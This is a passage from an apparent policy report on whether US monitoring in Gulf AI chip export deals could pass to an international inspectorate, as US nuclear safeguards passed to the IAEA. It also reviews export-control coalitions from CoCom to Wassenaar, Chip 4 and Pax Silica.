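The United States lost access to some information when the IAEA took over its inspections. The IAEA could not pass on what it learned in Japan without Japan's consent, because members feared that inspectors would spy for their commercial rivals. In 1965 a congressman asked whether the United States would receive the IAEA's full reports on an Israeli reactor that the United States had helped to supply. A State Department official said that was "not the intention". American representatives would see only what the Board needed to know, although the IAEA would have to give the Board full details of any violation.

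The agreement also covered used fuel that countries often sent back to the United States, where the plants that reprocessed it also did military work. At an August 1962 hearing, recorded in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962), Representative Craig Hosmer asked how Washington could stop inspectors from following the fuel into those plants. The 1963 agreement let the United States place an equal amount of other nuclear material under safeguards, and the inspectors would visit that material instead.

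### Pressure on the other partners

The wider policy came from a State Department advisory committee under the physicist Henry Smyth, who was also the American representative to the IAEA. In May 1962 the committee recommended that the United States transfer its bilateral activities to the agency "wherever practical". Congress's Joint Committee supported the idea, but its chairman pointed out that many partners preferred bilateral agreements. He also noted that American officials were discussing a new one with India, which seemed to contradict the Smyth committee's advice.

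Washington soon required IAEA safeguards in every new or amended agreement, except with Euratom. Fischer reports that every partner but Japan at first objected strenuously. They knew the American inspectors and got on with them, and a Swiss official told Fischer that the Americans were usually friendly and easy-going. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, might come from a hostile state. Optimists about the chip deals tend to expect the opposite, with partners pressing a reluctant Washington for common rules.

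Kennedy administration officials debated whether to persuade the partners or coerce them, and generally preferred persuasion. But they had leverage, because many agreements were about to expire and the partners still needed American fuel. For example, while Israel resisted IAEA inspection, Washington renewed its agreement only for short periods, most recently for nine months. Once Israel accepted, Washington offered a ten-year renewal. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Congress that the short renewals had served to convince Israel and other countries to accept IAEA inspectors.

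Israel could still buy its fuel directly from the United States, as it preferred. The transfer covered only what the United States had supplied, and did not include Israel's second, larger reactor in the Negev desert.

By April 1965 the United States had concluded transfer agreements for 12 countries: Japan, Norway, Greece, Austria, the Philippines, Vietnam, Argentina, Portugal, Thailand, Iran, Taiwan (as the Republic of China) and South Africa. The agency's total workload, including items from other suppliers, grew quickly:

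| | Mid-1964 | Mid-1970 |
|---|---|---|
| States with safeguards agreements | 11 | 32 |
| Reactors covered | 36 | 78 |
| Other nuclear plants covered | None | 4 |

The IAEA's safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to almost $1.3 million in 1970. The agency took over the AEC's inspection work but not its inspectors. In 1965 it had eleven inspectors from eleven countries, including Hungary, Burma, Argentina and the Soviet Union, and only one was American. The legal rights and methods carried over much more than the staff did, which gives some reason to doubt that officials trained under the chip deals would one day form the core of an international inspectorate.

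### Inspectors in American reactors

At the IAEA's General Conference in 1960, the United States also offered to place four of its own reactors under the agency's safeguards, according to the *Report of the United States to the Fourth Regular Session*. In 1964 it added the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, which could produce more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year and was then the largest reactor the agency had inspected. By the following spring, inspectors had made 23 visits to American reactors. Two of the three visits to Yankee were unannounced, including one by a single Argentinian inspector.

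These visits could not reveal much about American weapons, because the government built them elsewhere. They gave the agency practice inspecting a large reactor and helped American diplomats argue that inspection did not violate sovereignty. No other country had volunteered a reactor by April 1965, and one congressman complained that he would like "a little quid pro quo".

Equal treatment became an issue again when governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1967 Japan and the Euratom members without nuclear weapons objected that only states without such weapons would have to accept inspection, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. The United States responded by offering to accept safeguards on its civilian facilities. It signed an agreement to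 do so in 1977, and the agreement took effect in 1980.

### Why Washington gave up the work

American officials had several reasons for the transfer. They thought a single system would be more efficient than many bilateral ones. The IAEA also paid for its inspections in Japan, so other members shared an expense that the AEC would have borne alone, although the United States was one of the agency's main supporters. Seaborg argued that international inspectors would be more objective, which mattered because not everyone would believe an American finding that an ally had kept its promises. He also hoped the system would lead to broader arms control.

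Competition between suppliers was probably a stronger reason for the transfer. Canada and Britain also put safeguards in their bilateral agreements, as the Canadian paper *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports* describes, but a buyer could look for the seller with the fewest requirements. Officials from five Western powers concluded in 1959 that without a standard common to all suppliers, those who inspected would lose sales and influence to those who did not. Each power reserved the right to drop its own safeguards if they could not form a common front. The AEC told Congress in 1965 that competition among suppliers over safeguards "would create a major threat to the system". An IAEA standard allowed Washington to ask its competitors to adopt rules that were not simply American. Britain soon began transferring its own inspections to the agency.

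Handing over the inspections also cost Washington little bargaining power. It still decided who received fuel and could still refuse the next shipment.

### The Soviet change of position

In June 1963 the Soviet ambassador surprised the Board by saying that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. He voted to extend the rules to reactors of any size and to review the whole system. In February 1965 the Board provisionally approved the new document, INFCIRC/66, with no votes against. Revisions added reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968.

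Fischer has no doubt that the Soviet Union came to favour stronger international inspection mainly because of West Germany's growing nuclear programme, even though nobody could promise that inspection would ever reach West Germany. Relations between Washington and Moscow had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the Soviet Union may have regretted helping China towards a nuclear weapon before the two countries fell out.

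India's opposition had already weakened. In February 1963, four months before the Soviet announcement, the Board agreed without a dissenting vote to prepare to extend safeguards to large reactors. Fischer suggests that India did not object because Canada and the United States were about to sell it such reactors. By 1965, India was among the 20 American partners that had accepted IAEA safeguards on items from the United States.

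The order of events matters for the comparison with chips because it shows that a group of willing states could start without the rival superpower. The Board adopted its first rules over Soviet opposition, and the United States and Japan began planning the transfer of inspections to the IAEA two years before the Soviet Union changed its position. Soviet support then gave the system an authority it had lacked and made a general treaty possible.

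### From single reactors to whole countries

The inspections transferred to the IAEA covered only particular items, so a country could let the agency inspect an American-supplied reactor and build another without inspection, as Israel did. The NPT, which took effect in 1970, closed that gap for its members by requiring those without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whoever had supplied it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The IAEA's Safeguards System* (2020) largely credits an American and a Soviet negotiator, George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, with giving the IAEA an explicit role in verifying the treaty.

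A committee open to all IAEA members then spent eight months writing a model agreement, which the Board approved in 1971 as INFCIRC/153. Unlike the bilateral agreements, it required each state to run its own accounting system, which the IAEA would check through independent measurements, and it limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points", where they would concentrate on the flow of material rather than the plants themselves. The committee accepted this narrower access so that inspections could cover entire countries, including industrial powers with secrets to protect.

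When a country accepted the new multilateral system, it and the IAEA suspended its older safeguards agreement rather than cancelling it, with the supplier's consent if the supplier was a party. The earlier transfers to the IAEA had replaced American inspections in the same way, so each older arrangement remained available if the newer one failed. INFCIRC/66 safeguards still applied in India, Israel, Pakistan, Cuba and Algeria at the end of 1995.

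Negotiations with Euratom and Japan took longer. The Euratom governments at first wanted the IAEA only to spot-check Euratom's inspectors. The two organisations eventually agreed that both would inspect, with a protocol to avoid duplicated work. They signed the agreement in 1973, but it took effect only in 1977. Japan had insisted on treatment as good as Euratom's and got nearly the same terms, which took effect in December 1977. The IAEA gave technical reasons for these special arrangements. Fischer calls those reasons a "convenient fiction", because the arrangements were needed to get West Germany and Japan to ratify the treaty. An exception that Washington had made for its closest allies in 1958 still shaped the general system nearly twenty years later.

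The transfers therefore contributed to the NPT system. Fischer credits them with much of the experience that the IAEA needed, and the agency could hardly have begun inspecting whole countries in 1971 if it had never inspected a reactor. But the obligation to accept those inspections came from a separate bargain between the superpowers, and few of the officials who arranged the first transfers expected it.

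Common wording also repeated the same gap across agreements. The early agreements copied the Statute's ban on using safeguarded items to further "any military purpose". In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful, which showed that the phrase left room for argument. From 1975 the IAEA's new agreements with states outside the NPT ruled out nuclear explosives of any kind. If the chip deals used a standard clause, any gap in it would likewise appear in every deal.

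### What remained bilateral

The United States handed over the inspections but kept control of supply and of much of what partners did with the material. For example, Israel could have its American fuel reprocessed only in the United States or in another country that the United States accepted. In 1978 Congress widened these consent rights in section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. A partner now generally needs American approval to reprocess or enrich American-supplied material or transfer it to another country, and the United States can demand the material back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement.

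The 2009 agreement between the United States and the UAE goes further. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory, although the NPT forbids neither. Before the United States would license major nuclear exports to the UAE, the country also had to bring into force an additional protocol with the IAEA, which gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA inspects Emirati reactors, but the United States set stricter conditions than the multilateral system required.

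An agreed minute attached to the UAE agreement promises the UAE terms no less favourable than those the United States gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE can ask for consultations on changing its own. The two governments therefore have a precedent for a similar promise on chips.

The United States also remained the leading power in the wider system. One reviewer in an H-Diplo roundtable (2024) finds this argument compelling and adds that American coercion played a larger part than the book under discussion allows, especially at the 1995 conference that made the NPT permanent. Multilateral inspection limited what American officials could see and do at a given reactor, but it did not end the hub-and-spoke pattern in nuclear trade.

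### How far the comparison holds for chips

Chips are at least as easy to count as nuclear material, because a manufacturer can number each one, whereas inspectors have to estimate the amount of plutonium in liquids and powders. When the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, in New York State in 1967, it sent ten inspectors to follow ten tons of used fuel, and they could not account for up to 0.3 percent of the material. But a full count proves less for chips than for plutonium. If all of a country's plutonium is in its proper place, none of it is in a bomb. If all the licensed chips in Doha were accounted for, inspectors could rule out smuggling of those chips, but not misuse of their compute.

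Counting also works only where inspectors are allowed to look. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, IAEA inspectors regularly visited 4 of the 85 structures while Iraq pursued parts of a secret weapons programme elsewhere on the site. A chip registry would likewise miss any smuggled or Chinese processors a country had bought.

The superpowers' shared interest is much less certain. Moscow came to support inspection because it feared what a third country, West Germany, might build. The chip deals' security terms are mainly meant to keep American technology from China, so Beijing has little reason to want anyone to enforce them. It might support inspectors who checked for dangerous AI development everywhere, including in the United States. That would be a different task, and Washington would have to open facilities that mattered more to its security than the Yankee reactor did.

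Competition between suppliers gives Washington less reason to share inspections now than it did in the 1960s, because buyers have no equally good alternative to American chips. That could change as Chinese chips improve. But in the nuclear case, the United States first sought a common standard with Britain and Canada, which already wanted safeguards. Agreeing on a standard that Chinese suppliers would also apply would be much harder.

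The United States also has more to lose from giving up its AI inspections than it did from giving up its nuclear ones. American officials learned little that they badly needed to know from reports on a Japanese research reactor. Records of who rents compute in the Gulf could reveal Chinese companies' efforts to evade export controls, and a confidentiality rule like the IAEA's would keep much of that information from American officials.

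Finally, the IAEA already existed in 1963, while no comparable body exists for compute. This difference is limited, because the agency opened without inspectors or rules and took six years to reach its first transfer of inspections. American negotiators had put the transfer clause in their agreements before the agency existed. The next chip deal could include a similar clause, suspending American inspection rights only while another body carried out the inspections. The published terms of the Qatari deal contain no such clause.

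## What the chip deals monitor and what a treaty could take over

The IAEA could take over American nuclear inspections partly because earlier agreements had set out what American inspectors had the right to see. By contrast, the security terms of the Gulf chip deals are mostly secret, so outsiders have to reconstruct them from government announcements, one company's account of its own controls, and the general regulations BIS has issued alongside the deals.

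### What is known of the monitoring

According to the Commerce Department, the Qatari deal covers physical access to the chips, remote access to their compute and the identity of customers. BIS, it says, will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain also required reports. Pietsch (2025) noted in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was "engaging" with the two companies about the requirements when it announced the approvals, so some details may still have been open.

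Physical access rules determine who may enter a data centre and handle the servers. Remote access rules determine which accounts may run programs on the chips from elsewhere. Customer checks connect each account to a company and, through the company's owners, to a country. The operator is the only party in a position to gather most of this information, and the announcements name no recipient except BIS. On that basis, the monitoring probably works as follows:

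| Practice | Who gathers the information | Who receives it | What a breach can lead to | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access rules | Operator | BIS | BIS withholds further chips | The security standard, and whether American officials may enter |
| Remote access rules | Operator | BIS | The same, plus penalties for unlicensed service to Chinese companies | What operators must log, and for how long |
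| Customer checks | Operator, from its customers | BIS | The same | How far operators must trace a customer's owners |
| Regular reports | Operator | BIS | BIS withholds further chips | Their contents and frequency |
| Compliance checks | BIS | US agencies | A ban on unlicensed exports to the company | How many checks BIS makes, and what it finds |

A host government may see the same records, but no published term gives it a right to them.

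G42 helped design the system that monitors it. In a statement carried by AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, the company says that a "Regulated Technology Environment" will govern its chips. It says that it pioneered this compliance framework and that the framework has approval under BIS guidelines. This is a reasonable way to begin, because an operator knows its own facilities best, but an outside body would want to test the framework before relying on it.

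The announcements specify no penalty for a breach, although BIS has general powers to punish one. In November 2026 it put the company Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, a register of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) reported that they were listed over concern that advanced AI chips had gone to China. A committee of several US government departments decides who goes on the list, and it could add a company in the Gulf without any other state's consent.

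The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published far more detail about the conditions for selling chips to China. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 and similar chips requires an exporter to list the customer's physical security measures and identity checks. The exporter must also name any remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia or six other places. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as described, and BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy" of what the exporter certifies. If the United States can publish these conditions for its main rival, it is hard to see why publishing similar ones for Qatar would endanger security.

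### The UAE's exemption from chip licences

In July 2026, eight months after approving G42's first large purchase, BIS stopped requiring licences for the company's chips. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, which help determine what exporters can send them without a licence. The UAE had been in D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns, and D:4, which covers missile concerns. The chip licence requirement applied to countries in D:4. The new rule removed the UAE from both groups and placed it in A:5, alongside close American allies in Europe and Asia.

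That move alone would have freed every buyer in the country. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that BIS instead kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted these recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027
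- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule sets no limit on how many chips they may buy. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply again.

Most of the official reasons for the UAE's new status concern its wider relationship with the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites the UAE's standing as a "Major Defense Partner" since 2024, its support during the American military operation against Iran, and its trade with the United States and investments there, which BIS values at more than $1 trillion. BIS also credits the UAE with an effective system for controlling sensitive exports, and keeps an export control officer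 in the country. In its announcement, BIS said that the military partnership and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion together justified the new status.

In Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that Washington gave up important controls and got little for them. Licences had carried the security conditions on earlier shipments, including the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of the chips, and those conditions stopped applying to G42's purchases once it no longer needed licences. They expect the US government to have less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which could make it harder to protect the weights of advanced models from theft. The UAE appeared to make no new security commitments in return, apart from a reported promise that American investors would own most of G42. The three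 writers predict that Saudi Arabia, Israel and others will ask for the same treatment.

Several controls survive without licences:

- Chips may go without a licence only if the recipient and all end users are on the approved list, so G42 cannot simply pass its chips to an unlisted Emirati company.
- The exemption covers shipments to and within the UAE, not onward shipments to China.
- BIS's separate rules on prohibited users and uses still apply.
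- G42's approval expires unless BIS extends it or the company qualifies in another way.

These are mostly limits on where chips go and who holds them. The rule does not require G42 to report on its customers or meet a particular standard of physical security. The company may continue to do both, under its own framework or the 2025 agreement between the two governments, but outsiders cannot tell what it is still required to do.

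The change weakens the argument that the deals are training inspectors. According to Just Security, only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42 before the rule took effect. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* dates that batch to May 2026, so BIS had about two months to monitor G42's chips under the licence conditions. The exemption also makes freedom from monitoring a reward for being a trusted partner. If other partners get the same exemption, American monitoring will continue mainly in the countries Washington trusts least. A treaty inspectorate would need access to the largest data centres in all member countries, including the trusted ones.

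G42's promised conversion into an American company would give Washington more authority over it by bringing it under American law, and might make up for some of the lost conditions. But the conversion would not give any other state a role in monitoring the company.

### The November control on rented compute

Four months later, BIS restored one of the missing limits through a general regulation. American export controls had long applied to chips but not to renting them. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally use the same chip in another country, unless a licence condition prevented it. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security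 (2026) reminded exporters that chips for companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever those companies operate, but it did not order existing data centres to stop operating.

The November 2026 rule also covers compute that such companies rent, once the amount is "significant". It measures compute by *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication puts chips on a common scale, since a chip can usually perform twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

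989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, which is equivalent to about 760 chips with a TPP of 15,800 each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach it.

Operators cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work as one system. An operator that buys chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a large Chinese one also needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

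To comply with the rules, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications case by case, so some Chinese companies may still get permission to rent large amounts of compute. Companies that stay below the threshold don't need permission. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees, because it considers them less of a threat.

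The November control applies to G42 despite its exemption. Under the July rule, approved companies remain subject to BIS's restrictions on particular uses and users, and BIS placed the control among them. The control therefore addresses part of the criticism in Just Security, which was published before the control existed, but it does not restore regular reports or physical security conditions.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has to enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. One agency may therefore gain practical experience of monitoring while others decide what it should monitor.

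### What a treaty verifier would need

If several states, including the United States and China, agreed to limit the training of the most powerful models, each would need evidence that the others were complying. Inspectors would have to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for, and all the states would have to trust the inspectors.

The deals provide a start on an inventory of chips, because Washington has to know how many it has authorised. A treaty inventory would need to list each chip's serial number, performance rating, owner and site, and record when a chip broke or changed hands. It would also have to include chips in the United States and China, which no Gulf deal covers. Belfield's proposed registry would gather much of this information from six large companies, most of them American, without relying on the deals. Total processing performance (TPP)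 would be a useful rating for either kind of registry, because a limit based only on the number of chips would allow more computing power with each new generation.

Inspectors can read chips' serial numbers only when they visit a data centre. Between visits, a chip could confirm its location by answering messages from servers whose positions are known. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Doha sends a message and gets the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Doha. That rules out China, which is well over 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays.

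The chip would have to sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it. Otherwise, a nearby computer could answer in its place. Anyone who extracted the key could still fake the replies. The published terms of the deals do not mention such location checks, though the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Under a treaty, each side would also want to control some of the servers, since whoever runs a server could falsify the time of a reply.

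**Evidence of workloads.** The deals concentrate on who uses the chips. A treaty on AI development would depend on what they compute, and the November threshold is a poor guide to that. At 16-bit precision, a TPP of 12,000,000 corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. In practice a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 3 × 10¹⁷. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A customer just below the American threshold could reach that limit in

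10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 million seconds,

or about 39 days. It would take just over nine hours to reach 10²², the level at which the draft treaty begins to require approval and monitoring. The American control limits how much compute a customer can use at once, whereas the draft treaty limits how much goes into one model over time.

Billing records could help inspectors monitor training runs. If an operator recorded how many chips each customer rented and for how long, an inspector could calculate, without seeing any code, the largest training run the customer could have carried out. But a customer could split a run between unrelated operators, and a company that uses its own chips has no rental bills.

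It is harder to show what a large customer did. Under one proposed method, a developer saves copies of its model during training, along with the data used between them. Inspectors choose a short stretch of the training at random, repeat it on chips they trust and check that they get nearly the same result. Either the developer has to reveal sensitive material, or both sides need secure equipment that can do the comparison without revealing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that such tools were not yet good enough.

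The November rule gives operators a small reason to develop such evidence. A customer could claim the exemption for recommender systems while training a language model, and the operator could not detect this from the customer's name and owners.

A treaty would need inspectors whom both sides trust, but so far the only inspectors with a published role are American. A Chinese official would have little reason to accept a BIS finding that an American company in Qatar had obeyed a treaty, and Washington would not accept a Chinese finding about a site in Shenzhen. Mixed teams or an international staff could solve part of this problem if governments let them into sites where companies keep some of their most valuable secrets.

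### What carries over

A treaty body could use some of the American practices almost unchanged. Others would need a different recipient or a wider scope, and a few exist only because the United States controls its own exports.

| Practice | Could a treaty body use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TPP as a common measure | Yes | Anyone can calculate it from a chip's specifications |
| Physical access controls | Yes | They make it harder to remove or add chips unnoticed, whoever checks them |
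| Treating linked data centres as one | Yes | A large training run can also be spread across sites |
| Laboratory tests of chips | With changes | BIS accepts only laboratories with headquarters in the United States |
| Customer and ownership checks | With changes | They would have to cover large customers of every nationality |
| Operators' reports | With changes | They would need to go to a common body and include hours of use |
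| BIS site visits | With changes | The methods may carry over, but the inspectors need broader trust |
| Restrictions on customers with Chinese owners | No | China would be a member with the same rights as others |
| Exemptions for favoured companies | No | They depend on Washington's trust, not on the work a site does |
| The Entity List | No | One member would be judging and punishing the rest |

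Physical access controls that keep thieves out of a data centre also give its owner more control over what inspectors see. Customer checks are useful only for rented compute, but the most powerful models usually come from companies that control large clusters themselves.

### Reports to Washington and checks on each other

The main objection to treating the deals as preparation for a treaty is that partners report only to Washington, and their reports cover chips that might reach China. Mutual checks on AI development would require the United States to reveal information too.

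The difference also affects how far inspectors can rely on the operator. In a chip deal, Washington is mainly looking for a customer that has lied about its owners or an employee who has let chips leave the building. The operator usually has reason to help, because it wants more chips. Under a treaty, the operator or its own government might be breaking the rules. It could then alter the access logs, invent customers and direct inspectors away from part of the site. Most of the information collected under the deals comes from the operator, so a treaty verifier could use it to decide where to look but not as proof. The AEC's nuclear inspectors had the same problem and counted fuel elements themselves.

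The two tasks overlap somewhat. A large customer using a false identity could be a Chinese company avoiding export controls or any company hiding a forbidden training run, and in either case an inspector would look for unexplained use of many chips. Staff who had learned to find such customers would be useful to both systems. But a body that inherited only American methods and records would know a lot about Chinese companies' activities abroad and almost nothing about what American companies do at home. Beijing would have good reason to see it as an extension of the export controls.

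Inspecting the sites that American companies operate in the Gulf could partly correct this. Two-thirds of Qatar's chips may go to such sites. If inspectors from Qatar and other states could check these sites under the same rules that apply to QAI, American companies would undergo outside inspection without anyone entering a data centre in the United States. This would resemble Washington's offer of the Yankee reactor to the IAEA. It would test whether inspectors could do useful work without taking commercial secrets, but it would not reassure China about the largest American training clusters, most of which are in the United States.

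### Clauses that would allow a transfer

If Washington and its partners wanted to keep the possibility of a transfer open, they could write the following clauses into the next deal:

- **Duties that outlast licences.** The operator and its government would have to keep records and allow inspections whether or not the chips needed a licence. Without this, an exemption like the UAE's can end the monitoring.
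- **A public security standard.** The parties would publish the common requirements and keep only site-specific details secret.
- **Records that cover all large customers.** Operators would record each customer's identity, chips and hours of use in one format, whatever the customer's nationality.
- **Consent to share information.** Both governments would agree in advance that a future inspection body could receive these records, with limits on how it used commercial information.
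- **Replacement of inspectors.** American inspectors would step aside while that body did the work, as in the nuclear transfer to the IAEA.
- **Equal treatment of American sites.** The same inspectors would have access to data centres that American companies run in the partner state.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) offers a starting point for putting duties on governments as well as companies. The rule extended the Validated End-User programme, under which BIS approves sites in advance, to data centres. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country also had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure". A chip deal could turn that general assurance into specific obligations to keep records and admit inspectors.

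Washington could accept most of these clauses without giving up much now, because no international body yet exists to receive the records or replace its inspectors. Equal treatment of American sites would require an immediate concession. Microsoft or OpenAI might object to foreign inspectors in its Gulf data centres, and could build elsewhere if the deal required them. The partner would then lose investment, so it might be as reluctant as the companies to accept the clause unless neighbouring states adopted it too.

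## Semiconductor coalitions between bilateral deals and a global regime

A Gulf state would accept stricter clauses more readily if its neighbours accepted them at the same time, and a standing group of states could arrange that. The United States has led groups that restrict technology exports since 1949, and since 2022 it has tried several for semiconductors. Supporters of a wider agreement disagree about whether such groups grow into general rules. A much larger group eventually replaced the longest-lived one, but members gave up their power to block each other's exports in the process.

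### CoCom and the power to refuse

In November 1949 the United States and six West European governments agreed to coordinate their limits on exports to the Soviet Union and its allies. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris a few weeks later. It had no treaty and only a small staff, and it met in an annex of the American embassy. It eventually had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

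CoCom kept three lists, covering arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. Each government wrote the lists into its own law and licensed its own companies. A government that wanted to sell a sensitive item to a communist state had to ask the committee for an exception, which any single member could refuse. This rule also applied to the United States, which asked for more exceptions in the 1970s than any other member. The procedure therefore restrained CoCom's strongest member to a limited degree, and the chip deals most clearly lack such a restraint.

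Washington backed the procedure with a threat to cut off aid. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, or Battle Act, required the president to end American aid to any country that knowingly let listed goods reach the Soviet bloc. Western Europe still depended on that aid, so the threat was serious, but presidents repeatedly waived the penalty for allies. The threat also did not stop Britain from pressing successfully in 1954 for shorter lists than Washington wanted. During the Korean War the members had begun to restrict sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain announced, over American objections, that it would drop the stricter limits on China, and most of the other members soon followed.

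CoCom also had no inspectors. In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, shipped four large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controllers. The export papers described simpler machines that the rules allowed, but the machines actually shipped could shape quieter submarine propellers. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to CoCom in 1985. The Japanese government investigated and reported no violation. The police acted only in 1987, after American officials pressed the case.

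A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, about $16,000 at the time. In 1988 Congress imposed much harsher penalties, banning the company's products from the United States for three years and barring the federal government from buying from its parent for the same period. Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is disputed, since Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived. CoCom's committee could refuse an exception to its export rules, but the case shows that when a member failed to enforce those rules, only the United States could seriously punish the company.

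### A wider group without the veto

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and its members dissolved it in March 1994. Two years later, 33 states, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. It now has 42 members, but China has never joined.

The Wassenaar Arrangement took over much of CoCom's industrial list but not the veto on exports. Members still agree on the lists by consensus, but each government decides alone whether to approve a sale. Members tell each other about some of the sales they refuse. A government that approves a sale another member has recently refused is supposed to notify the rest.

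The effect of losing the veto depends on how many members can supply the same item. Suppose five can, and each would independently approve a particular doubtful sale with a probability of one in five. If all five must consent, as in CoCom, the sale goes ahead with a probability of

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03 percent.

If the buyer needs only one willing supplier, as in Wassenaar, the probability is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

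Real governments influence each other, so the actual gap would be smaller. But each new supplier makes a group that requires unanimity stricter, because the strictest member decides. Under national discretion the most permissive supplier decides, so new suppliers make the group looser and new members that cannot supply the item have no effect.

The Wassenaar Arrangement requires every member to agree to changes in its control lists, so Russia has been able to hold up new entries since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Other members have responded by writing matching controls into their own laws, forming a smaller group with no committee, charter or name. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of quantum computers and some advanced chip-making equipment, and waived the licence requirement for exports to states that had adopted equivalent controls.

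CoCom contributed its lists to a wider arrangement, much as the American tariff agreements contributed clauses to the GATT, but its force did not survive the change of membership. The former enemy could join only once the group no longer restricted it, which is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that a coalition against China will one day admit China on equal terms.

### Chip 4 and the controls of 2023

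In 2022 the Biden administration proposed a semiconductor group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which the press called "Chip 4". Together the four design and make most of the world's advanced chips. South Korea was the most reluctant, because Samsung and SK Hynix, its two memory-chip companies, have large factories in China and sell heavily there. Any formal group that included Taiwan would also have angered Beijing. Officials from the four held a video meeting about supply chains in February 2023, but they published no agreement, and the group never adopted rules.

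Washington had more success with a narrower request to fewer governments. It had restricted its exports of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and in January 2023 it reached an unpublished understanding with Japan and the Netherlands that they would do the same. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Dutch rules took effect in September, though neither country's rules named China.

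The three governments needed each other in a way that Washington's Gulf partners do not. ASML and Japan's Nikon both make the deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines that print all but the most advanced chips. If only the Netherlands had restricted exports of these machines to China, Nikon could have taken some of ASML's Chinese customers. Each country's restrictions were therefore more effective, and cost it less in lost sales, if the other imposed them too. But no published text obliges Tokyo and The Hague to keep their rules aligned. Each made its commitment to Washington, which rewarded both in December 2024 by exempting them from a new extension of American rules to foreign-made equipment.

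The 2023 controls are binding because national laws enforce them, and they affected trade more than anything Chip 4 produced. They are also hard to build on, because a fourth country could copy the Dutch and Japanese rules but would have no agreement to join.

### Pax Silica and its declarations

Pax Silica takes the opposite approach, with published texts, many members and hardly any obligations. Seven states signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). (The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune dates Israel's entry to January.)

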